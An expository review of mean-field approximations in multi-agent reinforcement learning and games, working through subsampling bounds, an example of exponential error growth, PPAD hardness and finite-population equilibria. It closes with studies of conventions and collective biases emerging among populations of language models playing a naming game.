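Two steps of the proof contain errors that make the bound too small. The first step doesn't account for small systems fluctuating more than large ones. Suppose every agent tosses a coin, moves left or right depending on the result, and stays there. The controller then picks a side and earns the share of agents on it. With one agent, the controller always picks correctly and earns 1 per step, but with 1,000 agents it earns about 0.51. The two systems have identical configurations before the toss, so the proof implies that they have identical values. The fluctuations of k agents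 shrink like 1/√k, so the theorem's rate probably still holds with a larger constant.

The second part treats total variation as half the largest error in any one share, but it is actually half the sum of all the errors. For a very large population split evenly between two states, the stated inequality implies that a sample of 100 is within 7.4 percentage points of the true split 95 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is about 87 per cent. Correcting this step roughly doubles the main term of the bound.

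### The bound for 1,000 batteries

In the battery example N = 1,000, γ = 0.9, and batteries and company each have two states and two actions. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, so that the worst possible loss is 10. Taking the published bound at face value:

| Agents sampled (k) | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 |
| 100 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 11.6 |
| 577 | 10.0 |
| 900 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 |

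For any k below 577, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the one that follows from the size of the rewards alone. Correcting the sampling step raises this threshold to about 850. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, a tenth of the maximum, the company would have to sample 996 of the 1,000 batteries.

The bound looks better for larger populations because the required k levels off as the population grows. A sample of about 1,460 agents brings the published bound below 10 for a population of any size, and that is a small part of a population of a million. Bringing the bound below 1 takes a sample of about 209,000 in a very large population.

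Anand and colleagues emphasise the case where k grows like the logarithm of N. The table's size then depends only on a power of log N, which makes it exponentially smaller than in mean-field Q-learning, and the loss still tends to zero as N grows. But for a million agents ln N is only about 14, and the bound on the loss is then about 79. If k equals ln N, k reaches 1,460 only when N has more than 600 digits.

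With k = 10, the theorem's formula also requires more than 10^15 simulated next states for each update of each entry. Anand and colleagues note that the formula's dependence on 1/(1−γ) may be loose, and they used 20 simulated next states in their experiments.

The bound is so large because the proof allows for the worst decision at every step. Suppose the right price is low whenever more than half the batteries are empty. If 80 per cent are empty, a sample of 20 fails to show an empty majority about three times in a thousand. If 51 per cent are empty, the sample is often wrong, but the two prices are then almost equally good, so the mistake does little harm. A small k should therefore work well in many systems, but the theorem doesn't show which ones. It gives the rate at which the loss falls as k grows, and the company would have to find a usable sample size by experiment.

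### What the experiments tested

Anand and colleagues ran two experiments, both with few agents.

In constrained exploration, a controller and eight agents move up, down, left or right on a 6 × 6 grid. The controller is rewarded for moving back and forth along one axis, and the agents for moving around it along the other. This is a simplified version of robots clearing a damaged warehouse under guidance. The reward rose steadily as k went from 1 to 8, but for k below 8 it was only slightly lower than with all eight agents. This system has the structure the theorem requires. But with eight agents, even k = 4 is half the population, so the result doesn't test whether a small fraction is enough.

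The Gaussian squeeze is a standard test problem about congestion. Each agent chooses a number, the sum x of these numbers should be close to a target μ, and the shared reward is x × exp(−(x−μ)²/σ²). For example, several controllers might each release cars onto a main road that should be neither empty nor jammed. An experiment with 8 agents measured learning time, which was much shorter for small k, and one with 50 agents measured reward, which again rose with k.

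The experiment differs from this description in ways that weaken the test. The controller has only one action, and its state is the average of the agents' states, rounded up. That state depends on every agent, which the theorem excludes. An agent's action doesn't affect any agent's next state, including its own, and enters the reward only through a cost equal to the larger of the agent's state and its action. As the paper defines the problem, always choosing zero is optimal and requires no observation of any agent. So the rise in reward with k can't come from better information about the other agents, but it may come from a less noisy table.

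Larger samples did better in the experiments, consistent with the theorem. The experiments don't show how the method performs when k is 20 and N is 1,000, the kind of case where someone would want to use it.

### Agents that matter to some more than to others

A warehouse robot is affected by the robots in its own aisle and hardly at all by those at the far end of the building. If only ten of 1,000 robots affect it, a uniform sample of 20 includes none of them about 82 per cent of the time.

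*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to deal with this by sampling neighbours in proportion to their influence. A graphon is a function W(x, y) that gives the strength of the interaction between agents at positions x and y, with positions running from 0 to 1. For cars on a road, W might fall off exponentially with distance. There is no central controller. At every step, each agent draws k neighbours with replacement, with probability proportional to W. A plain count of the sample then estimates the weighted configuration that the agent faces. The agents learn in a system of k + 1 agents and all use the same table.

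This model is more general than the battery system because an agent's next state and reward may depend on its neighbours' configuration, but it assumes that both change smoothly with that configuration. If the configuration changes by d, the probabilities of the agent's next state change by at most a Lipschitz constant times d. The method also needs a simulator and the weights W, and every agent must have at least one agent that influences it.

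The bound on the loss again falls like 1/√k and contains 1/(1−γ)². For agents with two states and two actions, γ = 0.9 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound drops below the worst possible loss at about 7,200 draws per agent per step.

The bound grows only in proportion to the Lipschitz constant, which is implausible near a tipping point. Suppose all agents influence each other equally and, around 50 per cent participation, each extra point raises participation at the next step by two points, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. A very large population at exactly 50 per cent stays there on average, while one at 51 per cent reaches 100 per cent in six steps. If the reward is the share participating and γ = 0.9, the two starting points differ in value by about 3, but the inequality behind the bound allows a difference of at most 0.8. Sampling error in such a system can grow at every step, so a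 forecaster shouldn't apply the bound there.

The experiment used 25 robots on a 5 × 5 grid, and each robot interacted only with those within a distance of 0.3 on a floor one unit wide. Robots could be idle, moving or working. A robot was less likely to start work, and received a lower reward, when more of its neighbours were working. Over 30 runs of 100 steps, sampling about eight or more neighbours gave performance close to the best achievable, while the version without sampling used 24.

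On an evenly spaced grid, though, no robot has more than eight others within that distance, so eight draws are at least as many as its actual neighbours, although some draws will repeat. Crowding also keeps errors from growing in this experiment, because a busy neighbourhood discourages further work. The opposite happens in a riot or a market crash.

### A controller and agents that see less

SUBSAMPLE-MFQ needs every agent to observe k − 1 others at every step, which agents often cannot do. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026), the controller observes k agents, and each agent observes only itself and the controller. With k = 20, the company would observe 20 batteries per step, and each battery would need only the price and its own state.

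With so little information, the best joint rule is generally out of reach. Anand and Karmarkar look for a Nash equilibrium instead, with one rule for the controller and one shared by all the agents. Their algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, works in rounds:

1. Keep the agents' rule fixed and learn the controller's best reply, using a table for a system of k agents.
2. Keep the controller's rule fixed and learn the best shared rule for the agents.
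3. Accept a new rule only if it raises the estimated value by more than a set tolerance, and stop when a new rule makes less difference than that.

The rounds must end because all agents have the same reward. Each accepted change raises the same total, which cannot exceed r/(1−γ). In a game with conflicting interests, one player's improvement could undo another's, and the process might cycle.

The system has the same structure as the batteries: the agents are alike, they affect each other only through the controller, and the reward is an average. Anand and Karmarkar prove that, with high probability, the result has exploitability of at most 2η, where

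η = 2r/(1−γ)² × ( √( ln(2SC√k) / (2k) ) + 5/√k )

For the batteries, 2η falls below the largest possible gain of 10 only when k reaches about 78,000, so this theorem also gives a rate but not a usable sample size. The bound omits the factor for sampling without replacement, so it doesn't improve any faster as k approaches N.

An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome, even when everybody shares the reward. Suppose the company and the batteries each choose a daytime or a night-time schedule. The reward is 1 if both choose daytime, 0.5 if both choose night-time, and 0 if they differ. Night-time for both is an equilibrium because switching alone would reduce the reward to 0, and the alternating algorithm will stay there if it reaches it first.

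A single battery's own rewards add at most 0.01 to a total that can reach 10, so unless its behaviour changes the price, it can do almost anything and still be close to equilibrium. The algorithm's second step is a more useful check because it compares the present rule with one that all the batteries would adopt together.

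## A game in which the mean-field forecast needs exponentially many agents

Anand and colleagues could limit the loss from sampling because each battery's next state depended only on its own state and the company's price. In many populations an agent's next state also depends on what the other agents are doing, so a small error in the configuration can grow from one step to the next. Every mean-field forecast contains such an error because it ignores the chance variation of a finite population. Yardim and colleagues worked out how far the error can grow and built a small game in which it ruins the forecast within a few steps.

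### How the error grows

Each of N agents acts for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The reward and the next-state probabilities depend on the agent's own state and action and on the configuration. Both have a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in the configuration can affect them. The forecaster solves the mean-field game for an equilibrium strategy, which all N real agents adopt.

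Their exploitability depends on the population update, the function that turns the configuration at one step into the expected configuration at the next. If L is the Lipschitz constant of this update, the exploitability is at most of order

H² × (L^H − 1) / ((L − 1) × √N)

or H³/√N when L is exactly 1.

The proof bounds the error at each step. Because the agents draw their next states independently, chance moves the shares by something of order 1/√N at every step. The update also multiplies the existing error by at most L, so after h steps the total error is at most of order (1 + L + L² + … + L^h)/√N. Rewards change smoothly with the configuration, so a player's expected total reward in the real game is close to the mean-field prediction, whether the player follows the strategy or departs from it. Since nobody gains by departing in the mean-field game, a player who departs in the real game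 can gain at most the sum of the discrepancies in these two cases.

The table below shows how many agents the formula requires to bring exploitability down to 1 in a game with 20 steps, where a player can earn at most 20. These figures assume the constant in front of the formula is 1, so they are useful mainly for comparing rows.

| Lipschitz constant of the update (L) | Agents needed |
|---|---|
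| 0.5 | 640,000 |
| 1 | 64 million |
| 1.5 | 7 trillion |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^17 |

Yardim and colleagues showed by example that the exponential growth is real and not an artifact of a loose upper bound.

### Six states and two actions

In their game, every agent is on one of two sides, Left or Right, and chooses action A or B. It then moves to one of four further states (Left-A, Left-B, Right-A, Right-B), which only record its side and its choice. At the next step it receives a reward and goes back to Left or Right at random. The probability of going Left is the same for every agent:

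½ + 8 × (share of agents who came from Left − ½)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If 51 per cent came from Left, each agent goes Left with probability 0.58. If more than 56.25 per cent did, everybody goes Left. The actions have no influence on any of this.

The reward for action A is the size of the agent's own side, and the reward for action B is the size of the other side, each divided by the size of the larger side. To make the equilibrium unique, the game adds a small bonus for the rarer action on the agent's side and a small reward for choosing B at the step where the choice has no other effect.

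At the start, each agent is on Left or Right with equal probability. In an infinite population the sides are then exactly even, and the formula keeps them even at every later step. A and B give the same reward apart from the bonus for the rarer action, so the only mean-field equilibrium, for any number of steps, is for agents to choose each action half the time.

With a million agents, the starting split is typically off by about 500 agents, or 0.05 percentage points. The table shows a run that starts with 500 too many agents on Left, leaving out the smaller chance variations that come later.

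| Step | Mean-field forecast for Left | Share on Left | Gain at the next reward from choosing A instead of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.05% | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 50% | 50.4% | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 50% | 53.2% | 0.004 |
| 6 | 50% | 75.6% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

All million agents are on the same side by step 8 in about four runs out of five, and by step 10 in about 98 per cent of runs. They stay there for the rest of the game. Because fresh chance variation can offset some of the eightfold growth, Yardim and colleagues prove only that, with a probability of at least 9 per cent, the imbalance grows at least fivefold in every round of two steps. At that rate, a million agents depart from the forecast after about nine steps.

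Adding agents delays the collapse very little. The initial imbalance shrinks only as 1/√N, so delaying the collapse by one round of two steps takes a population 64 times larger. Going from a million agents to a billion delays it by about three steps. Starting with exactly 500,000 agents on each side doesn't help much either, because chance makes the sides uneven at step 2.

The forecast of 50 per cent is exactly right as an average over many runs, since Left and Right win equally often, but it is wrong for almost every run. One half is a tipping point, like the unstable crossings of Granovetter's threshold curve, and the update has a slope of eight there.

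A sample taken at the start does not reliably show which side will win, because the imbalance is only 0.05 points. An observer who looked at 500,000 of the million agents would name the right side only about three times in four, and one who looked at 100,000 only about 60 per cent of the time. At step 4 the same run is 3.2 points off balance, and a sample of 1,000 gives the right answer about 98 per cent of the time. A trial run with 1,000 agents would also be a better guide than the infinite-population forecast. It would collapse about three steps too early and couldn't predict the winning side, but it would show that there is a collapse.

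### What the forecast costs a player

After the collapse, the reward is 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B. A player who follows the mean-field strategy chooses B half the time and earns ½ per round on average, while a player who always chooses A earns 1. Choosing A is also better before the collapse, since an agent is more likely to be on the larger side than on the smaller one. Over 200 steps there are 100 rewards, and with a million agents, always choosing A earns a total of about 48 more than following the mean-field strategy.

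The general theorem is that either N is at least of order 2^H, or every player's exploitability is at least of order H. Exploitability can't grow faster than that, because the most a player can earn also grows in proportion to H. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, and for 40 steps, about a trillion. Yardim and colleagues add that a more complicated game raises the required N almost to L^H, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the individual agent's transition probabilities.

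The constants in the proof are weak. Ignoring small terms, the guaranteed loss is H/4 − 24 − (5/9) log₅N, which for a million agents is positive only after about 115 steps. In the game itself, the loss begins around step 7.

Many models have no last step and use a discount factor γ instead. The forecaster then looks for a configuration that reproduces itself, together with a strategy that is optimal against it. For γ above 0.71, Yardim and colleagues adapt the six-state game and prove that the exploitability is at least of order

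N^(−log₂(1/γ))

For γ = 0.9 the exponent is −0.15, so halving the guaranteed loss takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with four times as many under the usual 1/√N rate. For γ = 0.99, it takes about 6 × 10^20 times as many.

The exponent comes from the time the collapse takes. In this version, the proof relies on the imbalance only doubling each round, so the imbalance takes about log₂N rounds to become large. Losses after that are discounted by a factor of about γ^(log₂N), which equals N^(−log₂(1/γ)). A patient player still cares about those losses and so loses most by trusting the forecast. The theorem describes a family of games, one for each N, because the proof makes the bonus for the rarer action shrink as N grows.

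### Finding the equilibrium can be hard too

The mean-field game is often easier to solve than the real one because it doesn't depend on N, the number of agents. But Yardim and colleagues prove that in the worst case solving it is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game between players with different payoffs.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though perhaps no quick way to find one. In the defining example, arrows connect points into paths, with at most one arrow leading into each point and at most one leading out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find an end. That path must end somewhere because there are finitely many points. If a short program computes the arrows for points named by 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 points, and following the arrows could take longer than the age of the universe.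 Nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. As Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, a problem is complete for PPAD if it is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for any complete problem would give a fast method for all of PPAD.

Yardim and colleagues prove three results of this kind:

1. Finding a configuration that reproduces itself is PPAD-complete even when the strategy is fixed and nobody has any choices to make.
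2. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with only two steps is PPAD-complete even if the other agents affect a player's rewards but never its next state.
3. The two-step problem stays PPAD-complete when rewards are linear in the configuration, provided that the required accuracy is part of the problem.

The third proof turns a two-player game into a population. Half the agents start as player one and half as player two. Each agent picks an action by moving to the state that represents it, and at the second step receives that action's average payoff against the other half. An equilibrium of the population is an equilibrium of the original game. In this case, a method that slows down only moderately as the accuracy increases may still exist.

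These results assume that PPAD is hard, which nobody has proved. Solutions to PPAD problems can be checked quickly, so if P equalled NP (if every problem with quickly checkable solutions were also quickly solvable), PPAD would be easy as well. A proof that PPAD is hard would therefore settle P versus NP, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, still lists as the biggest open problem in mathematics. There is indirect evidence from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from the assumptions behind modern encryption.

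It is less clear how much this matters to a forecaster. The hardness result concerns the worst case as the number of states grows, and Yardim and colleagues solve their own six-state game by hand. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises the question of how often such hardness turns up in real economies, but leaves it open. A more direct worry for anyone who predicts behaviour from equilibria is that if no computer can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, ten thousand trading programs may not find it by trading either.

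### When the problem goes away

The forecast fails in the six-state game because the update magnifies differences between configurations. If no update, under any strategy, ever moves two configurations further apart, errors add up without being magnified, and the number of agents needed isn't exponential. For the discounted game with no last step, the exploitability is then at most of order 1/((1−γ)³√N). With γ = 0.9, 1/(1−γ)³ is 1,000, so it still takes about a million agents to bring this expression down to 1, when the most any agent can earn is 10.

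The condition always holds in one common situation, when the others affect a player's rewards but not its next state. The update then multiplies the configuration by a fixed table of probabilities, which can't increase the distance between two configurations. Commuters fit this situation if each one's starting point the next day depends only on where they drove. Batteries that share a power line don't, because the line fails when too many charge at once, so the others do affect a battery's next state.

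The second hardness result still applies, so an accurate mean-field equilibrium may be hard to compute. Known algorithms do converge if rewards also fall as a choice becomes more crowded, as on the two roads. For games with no last step, the usual algorithms require an update that strictly shrinks differences and an artificial reward for randomising. Yardim and colleagues point out that this reward biases the answer.

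The proof also suggests that a simple strategy, always choosing A, does well in the six-state game. If everyone follows it, a player can gain at most on the order of log₂N / H per step by switching, or about 0.02 for a million agents and 1,000 steps. The mean-field calculation misses this strategy because the two sides never become uneven in an infinite population, so the tiny bonus for the rarer action alone determines which action is better. A forecaster could have caught the problem by checking the slope of the update at the predicted configuration or by simulating a few hundred agents.

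*Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) describes a related difference between finite and infinite populations. In the infinite game, a player faces an ordinary one-person decision problem because the configuration follows a fixed path. In a finite game, this need not be true if the player can't observe the configuration or if the others use different strategies. The player's own history may then contain useful information about everybody else. In the six-state game, for example, just being on Left is evidence that Left is the larger side.

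### Equilibria that exist only in finite games

A forecaster needs to know whether a mean-field equilibrium is a good guide to a finite game, and also whether the finite game has equilibria that the mean-field game lacks. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma.

Each of N players either cooperates or defects, meets the others at random, and occasionally gets a chance to switch. When two cooperators meet, each incurs a cost of 1, and when two defectors meet, each incurs a cost of 2. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator incurs a cost of 3 and the defector incurs none. If a share d of the population defects, the expected cost is (1 − d) + 3d for a cooperator and 2d for a defector, so defecting always lowers a player's cost by exactly 1. The only mean-field equilibrium is therefore for everybody to defect, at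 a cost of 2 each.

Now suppose all N players follow a different rule: cooperate as long as everybody is cooperating, and defect otherwise. A player who follows the rule incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time. A player who defects saves 1 at first, but the others defect as their turns come, and soon everyone has a cost of 2. With future costs discounted at rate β, the total cost of following the rule is 1/β, and for large N the total cost of defecting is at least 2/(β(β+1)). For β = 0.1 these are 10 and about 18. The rule is therefore an equilibrium whenever β is below 1 and N is large, and the population's cost is half what the mean-field game predicts. This holds for a million players as well as for a thousand, so the forecast doesn't improve as the population grows.

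The equilibrium vanishes in the limit because a single defector among infinitely many players leaves the configuration unchanged, so nobody can punish the defector. In a large finite population, punishment is possible, but every player has to notice one defector among N, whom a random sample will usually miss. A single accidental defection also ends cooperation for good. If each player has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting by accident at each turn, a population of 10,000 will have its first accidental defector after about a hundred turns each. Such equilibria therefore look unlikely among large numbers of people, but programs that can read a complete public record of each other's actions could sustain one for longer.

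In this game the threat works only because there is no last step. At a known last step everybody would defect, and so they would defect at the step before as well. Doncel and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a third option, punishing, which has a cost of 3 for each player when everyone does it. Everybody defecting and everybody punishing are then both mean-field equilibria. In the finite game, players can cooperate for a while and then defect, under the threat that any early defection leads to punishment until the end. Their cost is then lower than in either mean-field equilibrium.

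Doncel and colleagues also prove that if each player's strategy depends only on the player's own state and the time, then every sequence of finite-game equilibria has limits as N grows, and all the limits are mean-field equilibria. The problem comes from strategies that react sharply to the exact configuration, such as a rule that changes when the share of cooperators drops from 100 to 99.99 per cent.

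### Games with several mean-field equilibria

Even when every finite equilibrium has a mean-field counterpart, the mean-field game may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose 10,000 traders choose between two exchanges, and each trader's payoff is the share of the others on the same exchange. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the first exchange, for everyone to choose the second, or for each trader to toss a fair coin independently. The mean-field calculation finds these equilibria but doesn't determine which one the population will reach.

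A sample of the running population can help. If 60 per cent of the traders are already on the first exchange and traders move towards whichever exchange pays more, the first exchange will win, and a random sample of two hundred will almost certainly show that it is ahead. A sample doesn't help when the split is nearly even, for the same reason as at step 0 of the six-state game.

Many convergence theorems avoid the difficulty by assuming that the mean-field equilibrium is unique. *Risk-averse mean field games* (Cheng and Jaimungal, 2023) drops this assumption. For any N players whose strategies change smoothly with the configuration, it constructs a mean-field counterpart whose configuration is close to the real one when N is large, and whose exploitability is at most the players' average exploitability plus a small error. Conversely, an approximate mean-field equilibrium yields an approximate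 equilibrium for N players. The smoothness condition excludes the punishment rule of Doncel and colleagues.

Cheng and Jaimungal use exploitability because real populations are usually only near an equilibrium. As with Granovetter's crowd, though, low exploitability doesn't determine the configuration. Their theorem therefore matches approximate equilibria with approximate equilibria, but doesn't show which one will occur.

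They also distinguish strong equilibria, in which the configuration follows one fixed path, from weak ones, in which the path itself is random. Lacker proved convergence to weak equilibria under much milder conditions on the players' strategies. A random path can be the better forecast. After step 10 of the six-state game, "everybody on Left or everybody on Right, with equal probability" describes a million agents far better than any single path could.

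### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the 1/√N rate and looks for conditions under which the factor in front of it stays manageable. Static games are the easiest case because agents carry no state forward, so errors cannot build up from one step to the next. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) reports simulations with 20, 100 and 1,000 agents who each learn separately. With more agents, play settled at a lower exploitability but in most cases took slightly longer to settle.

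*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) studies a designer who sets the rules of a multi-step game and wants to predict how a large population will respond. Under Lipschitz conditions, the players' exploitability and the error in the designer's objective are both of order 1/√N. Any growth with the number of steps is in the constant.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) presents a method that learns strategies for thousands of agents from recorded play. Its bound depends on time through a factor H² and an exponential factor. A separate assumption keeps the exponential factor below a fixed constant, but any such assumption fails for a population like the one in the six-state game once the game is long enough.

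Members of real populations also differ from one another, unlike those in the model. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025, revised 2026) allows every player to have different rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. The forecaster sorts the players into groups, replaces each group's members with one typical member, solves the resulting mean-field game and gives every player the strategy of its group. The average exploitability is then at most the average exploitability in the mean-field game, plus an error from the finite size of the groups and another from the differences between players in the same group.

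Smaller groups reduce one error but increase the other. If the regulator sorts 10,000 trading programs into 100 groups of 100, the programs in each group can be very similar, but chance alone will typically shift the share selling in an evenly divided group by 5 percentage points. With two groups of 5,000, the chance error falls to 0.7 points, but each group mixes programs that behave quite differently. Cont and Hu treat the choice of groups as an optimisation problem, which for very large populations is close to K-means clustering, a standard method that sorts data points into groups around their averages.

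The bound covers only the average player. In a population of 10,000 with an average exploitability of 0.01, one player could still gain 100 by changing strategy if nobody else could gain anything. If that player is a trader who owns half the shares, the average is little help in predicting what the market will do next.

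## Language models agreeing on a word, and how group size changes the result

The traders choosing between two exchanges could all end up on either one, and an equilibrium calculation doesn't determine which. A forecaster who knows how each agent responds to what it has seen can make a better prediction. This is easy to try with language models, because every copy of a model has the same response function and a researcher can test one copy as often as necessary.

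The usual test case is the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in the 1990s to study how a group without a leader arrives at shared words. At each step, the experimenter picks two agents at random, and each says a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group. Everyone saying the same word is a Nash equilibrium, whichever word it is.

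### Conventions among 24 agents

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 copies of the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Each agent chose among ten letters. Its prompt listed its last five encounters, including both players' letters and the points (100 for a match, −50 for a mismatch), but did not mention a wider population.

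Groups settled on a single letter with every model, and within 15 rounds with all but the oldest. Larger groups, of up to 200 agents, agreed about as quickly. Some letters won far more often than others, even though each agent saw the letters in random order.

When Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin. Groups of these agents still favoured M. This is a collective bias, a preference that appears in the group but not in its members, and it arose within three encounters. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. The bias came from agents with two mismatches. An agent that said M when its partner said Q, then Q when its partner said M, chose M next with probability 0.85. With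 the letters reversed, an agent chose Q with probability only 0.45. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability of choosing M at the third encounter was 56 per cent. Matches on M then became more common, which led more agents to repeat it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention by starting groups in full agreement and adding a committed minority of agents who always say the other word. The minority needed to turn the group ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent (16 agents in 24). It took a larger minority to overturn the strong word, which is the one groups tend to settle on when they start from scratch, than the weak word. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the weak word abandoned it without any committed agents. In a laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

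### Replacing the model with a table of its answers

Larger groups soon require too many model calls to simulate directly. With 10,000 agents, each run has 15 rounds of 10,000 encounters, and each encounter takes two calls, so a thousand runs take 300 million calls.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoided nearly all of these calls in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words, an encounter can go four ways, because the agent and its partner can each say either word. An agent that remembers at most five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues prompted the model with each memory and recorded the probability of each word.

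They read these probabilities from inside the model. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next piece of text, and then draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. The prompt fixed the format of the answer, so the researchers knew where the word would appear. They took the scores w₁ and w₂ of the two allowed words at that position and calculated

P(word 1) = exp(w₁/T) / (exp(w₁/T) + exp(w₂/T))

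The temperature T, set to 0.5, controls how random the choice is. At this setting, a word whose score is higher by 1 has a probability of 88 per cent. In a simulation, each agent looks up its memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability, without another call to the model.

The supplement to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (preprint; Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks. For one model and one pair of words, the researchers generated 1,000 full answers for each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters. The answers differed significantly from the table in four cases, about three of which would be expected by chance. The researchers also ran whole groups directly for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations. Each comparison used only 50 runs, or 20 for Llama,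 so an error of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

### What changed with the size of the group

Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as {man, woman}. They ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents for each of the 44 combinations of model and word pair.

Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, created new ones and reversed others. GPT and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at the start, and their groups did so more strongly. Single agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Single agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of 24 mostly settled on "gay".

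The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. For {White, African}, GPT groups ended as follows:

| Agents (N) | Probability that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
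| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

(The preprint gave 0.626 for three agents.) For every model and word pair, all groups above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for Llama on {short, tall} and about 10,000 for Qwen on {Black, White}. The simulations went up to a million agents, according to Quadir's summary, published by City St George's, University of London.

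Two of Llama's results make forecasting harder. On {straight, gay}, groups reversed the individual preference only when they had six or more agents. On {old, young} and {less, more}, small groups agreed on a word but large ones did not. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, later used the same tables to run the last two pairs with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When any agent could meet any other, no run reached agreement within 100,000 rounds.

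### A rate equation for very large groups

Once the table exists, a forecaster can calculate the behaviour of an infinitely large group without simulating any agents. Let x_s be the share of agents whose memory is in state s. Flint and colleagues derive the mean-field rate equation

dx_s/dt = −x_s + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P(s | i, j)

The first term covers agents who leave state s, because every encounter rewrites an agent's memory. The second covers agents who enter it. A random encounter pairs an agent in state i with one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and P(s | i, j) is the probability that the first agent's memory then becomes s.

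That probability comes directly from the table. If q(i) is the probability that an agent with memory i says word A, then agents with memories i and j both say A with probability q(i)q(j), and only the first says A with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)). The other two cases follow in the same way. Each agent then adds this encounter to its memory and, if the memory was full, drops the oldest one.

The shares stop changing when everyone remembers only A or everyone remembers only B, provided the model then repeats that word with probability practically 1. To find out whether this agreement lasts, Flint and colleagues calculated how a small disturbance develops. Close to agreement, the disturbance grows or shrinks roughly like exp(λt), so agreement is stable if λ is negative.

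For GPT on {White, African}, λ is −0.62 for "White" and −0.92 for "African", so agreement on either word would last. For Llama on {straight, gay}, λ is 0.26 for "straight" and −0.06 for "gay", so agreement on "straight" falls apart, while agreement on "gay" would last. For Llama on {less, more}, λ is positive for both words, which explains why large groups never settle on one.

In 32 of the 44 combinations, both agreements are stable, and the starting point determines which one the group reaches. The set of starting points that lead to an agreement is called its basin of attraction. All agents start with empty memories, and from there the equation gives a single path.

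A simplified agent shows how a neutral start can lead to a one-sided result. Suppose each agent remembers the last three words it heard. It says A with probability 1 if all three were A, 0.9 if two were, 0.3 if one was, and 0 if none were. If a share x of all spoken words are A, the share produced by agents with such memories is

f(x) = x³ + 0.9 × 3x²(1 − x) + 0.3 × 3x(1 − x)²

The share stays constant where f(x) = x, at 0, 1/8 and 1. The values 0 and 1 are stable, and 1/8 is a tipping point. If agents toss a coin for their first word, the share starts at 1/2, well above the tipping point, so a large group ends up saying A. If the 0.3 were 0.1, the agents would treat both words alike and the tipping point would be 1/2, so this one entry in the table produces the strong collective bias.

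The simplified agents also show why committed minorities vary so much in strength. About 0.3 per cent of agents committed to A are enough to overturn agreement on B, but it takes about 13 per cent committed to B to overturn agreement on A. Passaro and colleagues measured the same kind of gap by running the real tables with 10,000 agents. The figures are medians over the word pairs:

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong word | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak word |
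|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

For Llama, 0.2 per cent is twenty agents out of 10,000. A regulator who inspects a random sample of two hundred would miss all twenty about two times in three. (The thresholds also change when agents can meet only certain others.)

### Why a small trial group can point to the wrong word

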